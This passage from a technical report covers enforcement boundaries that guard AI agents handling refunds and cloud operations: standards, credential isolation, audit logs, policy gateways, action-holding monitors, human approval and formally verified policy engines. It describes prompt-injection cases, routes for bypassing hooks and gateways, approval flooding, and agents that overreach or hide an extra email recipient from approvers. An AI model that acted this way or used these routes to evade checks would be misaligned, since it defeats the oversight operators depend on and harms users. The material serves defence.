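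Sha took a different approach, which Foo summarizes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo writes that the key to reliability is a simple and reliable core, and that the degree of diversity matters less. For both agents, working on a simple core seems better than adding diversity. A rule that compares a refund with a limit doesn't use the customer's message as input, so the text that misled the agent can't make the rule apply the limit incorrectly.

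### Finding a safe state

Switching to a fallback or refusing an action helps only if the result is safe. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each ran two separately written programs. In the railway signalling system around Gothenburg, Sweden, any disagreement between the programs turned the signals red, because a stopped train is safe. The Airbus A310's flap and slat control system disconnected after a short delay if its programs disagreed by too much. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so disconnecting was acceptable only because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without the system.

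A refund is like the train. If the boundary refuses or holds it, the retailer still has the money and can pay later. Deleting an unused volume is similar, since the company only pays for a few more days of storage if the deletion is delayed. Other work in the cloud is more like the aircraft.

Suppose the operations agent is moving the company's order records to a new database. It copies the records, redirects one service after another to write orders to the new database, and finally deletes the old copy. If the boundary blocks the agent halfway through the redirection, some services write to the old database and some to the new one, and each new order makes the two harder to reconcile. Stopping is safe before the first service moves and after the last one has moved.

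| Moment of refusal | What it leaves behind | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Before any service has moved | The old system, still working | Deny |
| After some services have moved | Orders split between two databases | Complete the redirection or run a tested rollback |
| Before the old copy is deleted | Two complete copies, one out of use | Deny, and let a person decide |

The boundary should therefore approve or refuse the whole migration before the first step, and a reviewer shouldn't approve a plan that lacks a rollback. Cumulative limits should also cover the whole migration. If the agent may make 50 changes a day and the migration needs 30, the monitor should reserve all 30 at the start. Otherwise the agent could reach its limit partway through and leave the orders split in two. The problem is worse in a running plant, where refusing to open a cooling valve can itself cause damage.

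Handing control to a person can also be unsafe. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it is going slowly, not knowing that there is black ice on the road. An engineer who finds a migration paused could make a similar mistake, so the boundary should report which steps have finished and why the migration stopped.

### What the standards bodies say about AI

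ISO and IEC, the organisations behind these standards, have begun to address AI directly. Their report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop a safety function, and ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. An enforcement boundary is closest to the last.

The report sorts uses of AI into levels by the role the AI plays. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the report's two agents and their boundaries.

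| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | A language model that approves or blocks refunds |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that looks for faults in the boundary's logs |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that drafts the refund rules |
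| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A model that helps to write a log viewer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | An agent whose good behaviour the company counts on to keep demands rare |
| D | Outside, and kept from affecting it | An agent that the boundary holds to its limits however it behaves |

A second scale classifies the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. TR 5469 predicts that deep learning models will fall into Class II or III. A large language model seems to me to be Class III, because nobody can yet say which properties to verify or how. If so, TR 5469 has no accepted method for using one at any level from A1 to C. Level D is the only level where the existing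 standards apply to every class of AI.

TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A company that sets a lenient target for the boundary because its agent rarely misbehaves is relying on the model to keep that rate low, so its use falls under level C. To argue for level D, the company has to design the boundary to handle any number of bad proposals and separate it properly from the agent.

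Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that TR 5469 is purely informative and therefore not binding, although courts may still treat such documents as a guide to good practice. Ladkin also argues that the report's description of AI is too narrow. It describes a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for instance to make a prediction. This description doesn't fit NASA's experimental aircraft, in which a neural network helped to control the flight surfaces directly. Ladkin wasn't writing about language models, but an agent that issues commands is closer to the aircraft than to a system that only makes predictions.

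A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because the general safety standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 contains the requirements and, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, covers non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 3 gives examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

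In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message from the head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, Kindermann (2025) expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but adds that one day they might have to explain why they didn't use it. The scope published by BSI includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. This modest addition may be the most relevant one for agents that handle money, because the failure rates in IEC 61508 don't account for an attacker who chooses the input.

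## Making every action pass through the boundary

A reliability target covers only the actions that reach the boundary, so it depends on complete mediation, which means that no action can take effect without passing through the boundary. A company can look for every route and put a check on each, but an action can still bypass the boundary through a route the company missed. Controlling the credentials works better, because an agent can't move money or delete a storage volume through a route that lacks them.

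### Where a check can sit

The prompt is the easiest place to put a rule, but also the weakest, because the rule works only if the model obeys it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the name "Pretty Please" for rules that a company leaves to the prompt even though ordinary software could have enforced them.

A hook is a small program that the agent's own software runs at set moments, such as before each tool call. In Claude Code, the hook receives the tool's name and inputs and can block the call. In its documentation, Anthropic calls one of the filters that decide when a hook runs "best-effort" and advises developers to use the permission system for a hard allow or deny. Some hooks also fail open. If a hook depends on a tool server that isn't connected, Claude Code reports an error and lets the action continue. Administrators can install hooks that users can't disable, but other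 hooks are defined in settings files that the agent may be able to edit.

A gateway in front of the tools runs outside the agent's process and can read requests in full, but only those that pass through it. Toyoda and colleagues work out that a plain gateway checks only tool calls sent over HTTP, which are one of their 15 routes from a decision to an effect. If the company also sends local tool traffic through the gateway, it checks three. A firewall can block direct connections to the internet.

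Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 test actions past ActPlane, which enforces rules in the operating system's kernel. The operating system could check 13 of them, but a real product may cover far fewer. ActPlane checked seven, and the eight it missed included all seven tool calls. A hook-like permission check combined with a gateway checked only the seven tool calls. Together, the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15.

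Operating-system checks also can't identify the customer or order behind a request, only the file or network address. *ActPlane* (2026) adds that older controls of this kind confuse the agent by returning opaque errors.

The last place for the boundary is the resource itself (the database, cloud account or wallet). It handles every request, whichever route the agent used, but has little information about the job. A payment processor, for example, can't check whether the person chatting with the refund agent placed the order. The resource's permissions may also be too coarse, like those of the PocketOS token.

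| Place | What the check can inspect | What it misses | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever the model reads | Any action the model takes despite the rule | Anyone whose text reaches the model |
| Hook | Tool name, inputs, session | What a program does after the tool has started it | Users, or an agent that can edit the settings |
| Gateway | The full request and reply | Traffic that takes another route | The gateway's administrators |
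| Operating system | Files, processes, connections | The business meaning of an action | The machine's administrators, or an agent with their rights |
| Resource | Every request made to it | The task and the reason for it | The account's administrators |

### Keeping the key with the boundary

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials that agents usually get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". A bearer secret works for whoever holds it. An agent that can read one can use it from any program and by any route, or reveal it to an attacker.

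Suppose only the gateway holds the retailer's payment key. The refund agent may still be able to start a background process or schedule a job that no check covers, but the payment processor will reject any request that comes from there. For every effect that needs a key, the verifier can therefore rely on a complete list of keys instead of a complete list of routes, which nobody can be sure of having. The payment processor or cloud provider can usually supply the list of keys.

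GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a working system built this way, in which agents maintain code repositories. The agent runs in a container with no secrets. A separate gateway holds the keys to the agent's tools, and a proxy holds the key to the language model. The agent can read the repository, but its changes go into a buffer. After the agent exits, fixed checks filter the proposed operations, limit their number (to three proposed code changes per run, for example) and remove secrets from the text. A separate job with its own permissions then applies the remaining operations.

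Taking secrets away from an agent can also take away things it needs. A coding agent uses compilers, scripts and settings from the machine it runs on, and some of those files contain keys. GitHub gives its agent a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's agents, each with a small proxy beside it that holds the keys. The proxy adds the right key to each outgoing request, so an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but does not get the keys. The attacker could still do damage if the proxy attached a key to anything the agent sent. This proxy limits the rate, destination and size of requests, but with only those checks it would forward a $4,000 refund on an $80 order. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) therefore proposes giving the agent permission for a narrow action, which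 a broker carries out with the key.

Exclusive credentials don't help with actions that need no credential. Anybody can fill in a public web form, which is how Claude sent the police a false tip. For those actions, the company has to restrict the agent's network connections.

### A record with nothing missing

Exclusive credentials can also make the boundary's record complete. An action that bypasses the log leaves no entry, so reading the log can't reveal it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proves a lemma that rules out such omissions under four assumptions. The paper's design has an Effector, the only component that makes lasting changes, and a Recorder, which signs log entries.

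1. Every lasting change within a declared area requires the Effector's credentials.
2. Before each change, the Effector sends an event to the Recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
3. No other credentials can make a lasting change in that area.
4. The Recorder's signing key is uncompromised.

The lemma concludes that every change m has a log entry e that the Recorder sealed before the change took effect:

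Seal(e) < Commit(m)

By assumptions 1 and 3, the change must have gone through the Effector. By assumption 2, the Effector had an acknowledgement before it acted. By assumption 4, nobody could have forged that acknowledgement, so the entry exists.

The Recorder seals each log entry before the Effector sends the payment, so no refund goes out unlogged. If the Effector crashes between these two steps, the log lists a refund that never happened. A daily total computed from the log to enforce a spending limit may therefore be too high, which delays some refunds, but it is never too low.

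The lemma doesn't establish that the action was allowed or that the amount in the entry is correct. Rhodes and Kang have a separate rule that the gateway must approve every change beforehand, and the Effector has to describe its own actions truthfully.

An old copy of the payment key in a forgotten file breaks assumptions 1 and 3. Rhodes and Kang include this possibility in their overall security bound as a term, ε_tc, which depends on how well the company manages its keys and can't be reduced by cryptography. An employee who sends refunds through the processor's website also breaks these assumptions, and the $2,000 daily total will miss those refunds unless the boundary imports them. The retailer can look for both problems by comparing the processor's list of payments with the log, since a payment with no log entry means that somebody can pay without going through the boundary.

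### The verifier's procedure

An architecture diagram shows where requests are supposed to go. To find out where they can go, a verifier needs to work through five steps:

1. List the credentials, starting from the resource. Ask the payment processor, the cloud provider and each database which keys, roles and accounts can cause each effect. Include those that can create or read other credentials, since an account that can read the store of secrets can get the payment key. Then search the agent's own environment. The audit in *Caging the Agents* found keys in shell start-up files, project folders and configuration files that any user could read.
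2. List the network routes. Record every address that the agent can reach, including schedulers, build systems and other services on the internal network. These services may hold keys of their own and act on the agent's requests.
3. Map each effect to its check. An effect without a check is a finding, and so is a credential that nobody can explain.
4. Attempt each effect from the agent's position without going through the boundary. Use a test order or an empty volume.
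5. Repeat the procedure after changes to the tools, credentials, network or software.

For the two agents, part of the map might look like this:

| Effect | Who should hold the credential | Check | Attempt without the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a refund | The gateway | Order, amount and daily total | Call the processor from the agent's server, using every secret found there |
| Change the stored daily total | The decision engine | The agent has no write access | Write to the database from the agent's server |
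| Delete a volume | The gateway | Storage inventory and reviewed plan | Send the deletion from a script, then from a scheduled job |
| Deploy new code | The build system | Review by a person | Commit a harmless change and see whether it goes live unreviewed |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the build system deploys whatever the operations agent commits, the agent can change production without a production key.

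The guardscope software by Toyoda and colleagues shows how to carry out the fourth step carefully. It replays a fixed set of actions without a language model, so every run is the same. Before it starts counting, it sends one action that the policy must deny, and continues only once the control has refused it. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would look like one that lets forbidden actions through. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened, and the software accepts a denial in the control's own log only if the sensor has no trace of the action.

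The same experiments give a reason for the fifth step. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a routine system update could accidentally disable such a check.

### Checking the reply as well as the request

A credential that only the boundary holds may still allow far more access than the agent's job requires. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise the issues of one engineering project using a credential that gives read access to many. The paper's solution, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), developed at the data company Redpanda, checks both what the agent requests and what comes back.

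OBPE's adapter first translates the call into an action, a resource, records and fields. The policy then denies, holds or permits the call. For a permitted call, OBPE can narrow the query, limit the number of records or remove fields that the agent is trying to write. Before the reply reaches the model, OBPE drops records and fields that the agent may not see and masks sensitive text. This filtering matters even for an agent that never leaks anything deliberately, because a reply can contain a secret or a hidden instruction.

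Two parties write the rules. The owner of the data sets a ceiling, and a second policy can narrow it for one agent. Suppose the owner permits a query q that returns up to n records with the fields F. The agent's policy adds the condition t (only its own team's issues), a limit of 100 records and a list of fields G. The agent then gets:

- query: q and t
- records: the smaller of n and 100
- fields: those in both F and G

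Adding a condition, taking a minimum or intersecting two lists can't enlarge the result, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. The agent's policy can't permit a call that the owner's policy doesn't. If the retailer's finance department set a ceiling of $500, the team building the refund agent could lower it to $200, but a rule setting it at $1,000 would have no effect.

Millstone and colleagues' proof requires complete mediation, accurate translation, and a platform that identifies the agent by a means outside the call. Without that identification, an agent could escape its narrower policy by posing as another agent. The owner can still mistakenly set the ceiling too high, and the proof doesn't cover masks that search free text for patterns.

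They tested a simplified version on 71 tasks with imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. They ran each task three times with each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 runs. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. The table gives the main results for four models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

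| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same prompt plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

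With the prompt, the agents revealed less in their answers but still read most of the data they shouldn't have read. The most relevant result for payments and production changes is that forbidden changes fell from 5.5% to zero. Most of the headline improvement was in data exposure.

Some scenarios contributed many more tasks than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Safe and useful completion, which requires completing the allowed work without a failure or a disclosure, rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). A language model judged whether the work was done. The gain was 19.1 points when a second model was the judge.

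Plain task fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but up to 17 of the 18 percentage points lost could come from tasks the policy was supposed to deny or hold. It was meant to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and all twelve counted as unfulfilled. Only five tasks were meant to pass unchanged, so the trial can't show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

On 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who adapted to each reply. The attacker caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs with the prompt alone and in 0.9% with OBPE. When Millstone and colleagues tried having a second model review the agent's messages, 58.6% of runs failed, because the reviewer acted only after the data had reached the agent or the change had taken effect.

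Some information still leaked. In four answers, the agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format, although OBPE had removed the address itself. In another run, the agent searched a hidden email field and reported how many records matched each search term, which revealed part of the field's contents.

The trial didn't test human approval, limits over time or cumulative totals, so it provides no evidence about a rule like the $2,000 cap. It also left out streamed replies and the write controls in Redpanda's commercial version. A fault in the imitation systems affected 116 of the main runs, but excluding those runs barely changed the results.

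### Holding an action until more is known

Sometimes only later events show whether an action is harmful. In an example from *Kairos*, a coding agent reads instructions on a web page to install a script that git runs automatically before each commit. Many projects use such scripts, so blocking them all would disrupt normal setups, but this one tries to send the user's private key to an attacker.

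The Kairos monitor runs the agent in a virtual machine and can release, refuse or defer each effect. It releases an effect if the values that determine it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to its destination. It refuses what an explicit rule forbids and defers everything else. In the example, the monitor puts the script in a temporary copy of the files, and the agent continues working. When the script runs and tries to send the key, the policy blocks the request. A judge, which can be a person or a language model, uses this as evidence against the script and discards it.

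How the monitor holds an effect depends on its type:

- Changes to files go into the temporary copy, which the monitor later applies or throws away.
- For a request whose reply hardly matters, the monitor gives the agent a stand-in reply and keeps the real request waiting.
- If the agent needs the real reply, the judge has to decide before the request leaves.

A refund could be held in the second way, but only briefly. An email telling the customer that the money is on its way would depend on the stand-in reply, so the judge would have to decide on the refund before the email could be sent.

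On AgentDojo, holding effects for a judge to review cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, while agents completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection. A strict version that refused those effects instead of holding them was not measurably safer, and its agents completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects without sending them to the judge.

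The judge can release only actions the policy has deferred and can't overturn a refusal, so the retailer should write its $500 cap as an explicit prohibition. The tests had no such prohibitions. When the attacker was adaptive, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. In the successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's.

Repeated holds also make an agent less useful. On longer tasks under attack, agents that had to continue past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those with two or more kept 62%. All these figures come from simulated tools connected to the monitor through an adapter, so they measure the quality of the monitor's decisions, not whether the virtual machine catches every effect.

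### Asking a person

The retailer requires a person to approve refunds above $200. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), such an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that then takes place. Similarly, European payment rules already require the code a payer enters to be tied to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes.

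In one design, the gateway stores the proposed call and writes the approval request itself. The request goes to the user's phone over a channel the agent can't read or write. The phone signs a digest, a short code computed from the full call, and the gateway executes the stored call once. If the agent submits different details afterwards, they have no effect. Unused approvals expire.

An approver's decision can depend on who writes the request. In one test, an agent had to email a report to the user's boss and secretly added a second recipient. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the second recipient. All 15 refused when they saw the gateway's description, which listed both recipients.

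Common agent software falls well short of this design. Kodathala and colleagues could test eight cases for whether an approval was tied to the action, and four let the action change after approval. They tested seven for flooding, and none limited how many requests an agent could raise.

The boundary should run every check again just before it pays, because the situation can change after an approval, even one bound to a specific action. Suppose a manager approves a $300 refund at 10:00, when the day's total is $1,600, and other refunds bring the total to $1,900 by 10:20. The $300 refund would now exceed the daily cap. Similarly, if the operations agent has approval to delete volume 17 because no server uses it, that approval should lapse as soon as a server starts using it.

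In Millstone and colleagues' design, a held call ends up approved, rejected or expired. An approval that arrives after the deadline counts as expired. If nobody answers, the action doesn't happen. They describe this design as part of Redpanda's commercial system, and the published version can hold a call but not resume it.

The person who approves actions may be the weakest part of the boundary. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on agents that exceed their instructions, participants approved 40.3% to 66.8% of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts, depending on the group. The participants weren't trained payment staff. But a reviewer who approves 40% of bad requests reduces the resulting losses only by a factor of 2.5, while even the loosest SIL 1 function would reduce them tenfold, so approval can't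 replace the cap.

Frequent approval requests make people less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than trust. A company shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a reason to stop asking.

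An attacker can create this fatigue deliberately by having the agent send many requests. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, flooding succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even with limits on the number of requests. The simulations used a simple model of a human approver, so they suggest a risk but don't establish how often flooding would succeed against real people.

The retailer can measure the problem in its own staff. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions using four interfaces. The study was designed to record decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests, decision time, workload and how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The retailer could mix test requests with known right answers into the normal queue, with payment disabled, and compare results on quiet and busy days. If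 managers approve more unsafe test requests when the queue is long, the retailer needs fewer requests or more reviewers. Raising the $200 threshold would shorten the queue, but the retailer would then pay more refunds that nobody has reviewed.

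## Proving that the engine and the policy are correct

Even if every refund reaches the boundary, the boundary can still make the wrong decision. The phrase "formally verified" can refer to any of three claims, and people often run them together:

- The engine implements its policy language correctly. If the rules deny a $600 refund, the engine returns deny.
- The policy has the properties its author wanted. For example, no combination of its rules allows a refund above $500.
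- The adapter describes the world truthfully. If the engine checks a refund of $80, the payment processor sends $80.

Engineers can prove that the engine is correct, or at least that a mathematical model of it is. They can do the same for the policy once someone has written the wanted property in a formal language. They can only partly do so for the adapter, because they could prove that it copies the amount correctly but not that the orders database matches what the customer bought. The documentation of Cedar, AWS's policy language, divides responsibility in a similar way. Users must write a schema (a description of the data's fields and types) that models their data correctly, and Cedar's developers are responsible for the program that checks policies against it.

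A flaw in software that connects Cedar to the web framework Express shows how the third claim can fail while the other two hold. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) gives the example of a site where only administrators may list all users at `/users`, but anyone logged in may view a single user at `/users/` followed by an identifier. If someone requested `/users/?x=1`, the connecting software treated `?x=1` as an identifier and sent Cedar a request to view one user, which Cedar correctly allowed. Express ignores everything after the question mark when it chooses a page, so it returned the whole list. NVD's *CVE-2026-55772* describes another flaw of this kind, in the code that passes requests from Java programs to Cedar's engine, and neither flaw contradicts any theorem about Cedar.

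### How Cedar decides

Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids an action, and specifies who may take it, on what, and under which conditions. The engine combines the rules as follows:

allow = (permit₁ or permit₂ or …) and not (forbid₁ or forbid₂ or …)

The engine denies a request if no permit rule matches. A matching forbid rule overrides every permit, and the order of the rules does not matter. Cedar has no loops, so a decision always finishes. *Cedar* (2024), the main paper on the language, explains that the designers balanced Cedar's features so that a program can translate any policy exactly into logic. Cedar keeps no history between requests, so the boundary has to supply the $2,000 daily total with each one.

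*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes an error, for instance because the rule refers to a misspelled field. This can surprise a policy author. Ignoring a permit rule is safe, but ignoring a forbid rule can let through a refund that the rule was supposed to block.

Cedar's validator catches misspelled fields and other type errors before the policy goes into use, provided that requests fit the schema. It doesn't rule out other kinds of error, such as overflow from adding two numbers that are too large. The retailer should therefore write its caps as conditions of the permit rule, so that if the calculation fails, the engine ignores the permit and denies the refund unless another permit covers it.

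### Connecting the proof to the code

Cedar's developers wrote its core both as a readable model in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and as production code in Rust. In 2024, the model had 1,673 lines and the production code had 15,693, partly because the production code included a parser and optimizations that the model left out.

Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties of the model, in 5,714 lines of proof. Four describe decisions: forbid overrides permit, the default is to deny, every allowed request satisfies some permit, and the order of the rules and any duplicates don't affect the result. The other three are that a shortcut for selecting the relevant rules never changes a decision, that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error, and that every function finishes. While working on the proofs, the developers found four bugs, including one that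 could make the validator run forever.

These theorems are about the Lean model, but customers run the Rust code. Differential random testing connects the two:

1. A generator makes up a schema, then data that fits it, then a policy and a request that use the data.
2. The Lean model and the Rust code each process the same input.
3. If their outputs differ, at least one of them has a bug.

The developers correlate the parts of each input because random policies would mostly refer to fields that don't exist, so the tests would cover little beyond error handling. In one case, the Rust code accepted a form of internet address that the model rejected. In another, the two versions measured string length differently, and the developers removed the feature because it confused users.

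These comparisons found ten bugs. Random tests of other properties, such as whether a policy survives being printed and read back in, found 11 more. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. The most worrying was in the operator `in`, which checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. The production code implemented it incorrectly, and the generator never produced an input that exposed the error.

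The number of tests matters less than their variety. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false", which tests almost nothing. The developers added another generator that reduced this share to 9.7%.

Cedar now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure software, and its language guide covers version 4.5. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that AWS runs about 100 million differential tests a night. By the earlier 3/n rule, one clean night supports a bound of 3 disagreements per 100 million inputs if future inputs resemble the generated ones, though an attacker's inputs may not. The evidence is still much stronger than a similar number of trials would be for a language model, because the Lean model supplies the expected answer to every test and nobody has to grade the results.

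### Analysing a refund policy by hand

A correct engine will still apply a bad policy. Cedar Analysis, a set of open-source tools from AWS, checks the policy itself by turning the rules into a formula and passing it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. The formula covers every possible amount, so nobody has to pick test cases.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a refund rule with a mistake in it. Let t be the customer's tier and a the amount in dollars. The rule permits a refund if:

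t = Gold and t = Platinum and not (a > 1,000)

The first condition requires the tier to be Gold and the second requires it to be Platinum, so no request can satisfy the rule, whatever the amount. The author meant "or". With that correction, a Gold customer's $500 refund satisfies the formula, so the rule can now permit something.

Two rules that look reasonable separately can also cancel each other out. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. For the permit to have any effect, some request must satisfy:

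t = Gold and a < 100 and not (a < 500)

No amount is both below 100 and at least 500, so the permit never has any effect. Someone may have meant to forbid refunds above $500 and typed the wrong sign.

The same method can show that a change to the policy has loosened it. Suppose the retailer permits refunds up to $500 unless the money would go to a new card. An employee adds a condition to the exception, so that it reads "unless the card is new and the amount is above $200". Let n mean that the card is new:

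old: a ≤ 500 and not n

new: a ≤ 500 and not (n and a > 200)

To find what the new version allows and the old one denied, combine "new" with "not old". The old version denies a refund if a > 500 or the card is new. The new version rules out a > 500, so the card must be new. But with a new card, the new version requires a ≤ 200. What remains is:

n and a ≤ 200

For example, the new version allows a $150 refund to a new card, which the old version denied. Every refund the old version allowed is at most $500 and goes to a known card, so the new version allows it too. The added condition has therefore made the policy strictly more permissive, and someone who takes over a customer's account can now have $150 sent to their own card.

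AWS's example has the same structure. A discount rule excluded limited-edition products, and an edit narrowed the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy refused, now gets the discount. The tool reports the change as "More permissive". AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four possible results, which depend on the answers to two questions:

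| Does the new version allow anything the old one denied? | Does it deny anything the old one allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

A company could use this result to decide who must approve a change. It might let one person approve an equivalent version but require a second reviewer for a version that permits anything new.

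Comparing policies can also prove that a safety limit holds. The retailer writes a one-line policy that permits every refund up to $500 and nothing else, then checks whether it allows everything the real policy allows. If it does, no combination of the real rules can let a larger refund through. A different person should write the one-line policy, because the proof would still succeed if one author confused cents with dollars in both policies.

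The analysis software can have bugs too. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Lean versions of five Cedar analyses, with proofs that they are sound and complete. Soundness means that if an analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every request that fits the schema. Completeness means that if an analysis reports a violation, the example it gives is real. Both proofs assume that the solver is correct. AWS runs a Rust translation of this software in production and compares it with the Lean version in daily random tests. Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers and found possible mistakes in the policies of three.

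Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a solver-based framework, similar to Cedar's tools, for its Common Expression Language. Google was concerned about policies that AI agents write, because an agent can fit a policy to the existing tests and still get other inputs badly wrong.

### LeanGuard

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a research system for agents that use tools, goes further than Cedar by including the history in the policy and the proof. In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange an item. Text hidden in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card and claims that the customer has agreed. LeanGuard denies the call because its own records contain no confirmation and the gift card isn't on the customer's account.

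The model supplies only the proposed call. LeanGuard's adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives from it the facts the rules need, such as who owns the order. A confirmation counts only if it matches the exact action, its arguments and the current state of the data, and it works only once. The rules can also refer to earlier events, using history operators like those described for the refund policy.

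LeanGuard has three kinds of rules. A permit makes an action eligible, a requirement is a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks the action. Sankar and colleagues define the decision as:

allow = (p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and error-free

Because of the last term, LeanGuard handles errors differently from Cedar. Suppose a rule forbids refunds on orders flagged for fraud, and the flag is missing because the fraud service is down. If reading the missing flag caused an error, Cedar would ignore the rule and the refund could go through, whereas LeanGuard would deny the refund.

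Sankar and colleagues proved that whenever LeanGuard returns allow, the call, the evidence and the history satisfy this formula. So that the theorem doesn't merely restate the program, they defined the meaning of the rules a second time, in an existing Lean library for temporal logic, and proved that the program agrees with that definition for every possible history. A script rejects any proof that relies on `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing step. The proofs cover the Lean code that makes the decisions, so LeanGuard doesn't need random tests to check that a separate engine matches a model. Like the earlier guarantees, this one holds only if the facts are accurate and mediation is complete.

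A decision can also become wrong between approval and payment. Suppose the day's refunds total $1,900 and LeanGuard admits an $80 refund. The payment processor doesn't respond, so the agent tries again. If the total went up only after a confirmed payment, it would still be $1,900, and LeanGuard would admit a second $80 refund. The customer might then be paid twice, bringing the day's total to $2,060.

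LeanGuard prevents this by recording a reservation before it sends the call. This brings the total to $1,980, so the monitor denies the second $80. If the call's outcome stays unknown, the reservation remains, so the total can be too high but never too low, as with Rhodes and Kang's log.

#### What the tests measured

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. τ²-bench consists of customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. DTap adds attacks on the agent. An attack is direct if the harmful instruction is in the user's request and indirect if it is in material the agent reads. For the results in the table, LeanGuard sent the agent a message after each refusal identifying the rule it had broken.

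| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: runs with a violation, according to a model acting as judge | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| DTap: successful direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: successful indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero in the first row follows from how the system works. A call counts as forbidden if LeanGuard's rules deny it, and LeanGuard executes only calls its rules allow. The result shows that the parts were connected properly, but not that the rules were right. The 33 forbidden calls without a guard are a minimum, because nobody could check afterwards whether the customer would have confirmed each action.

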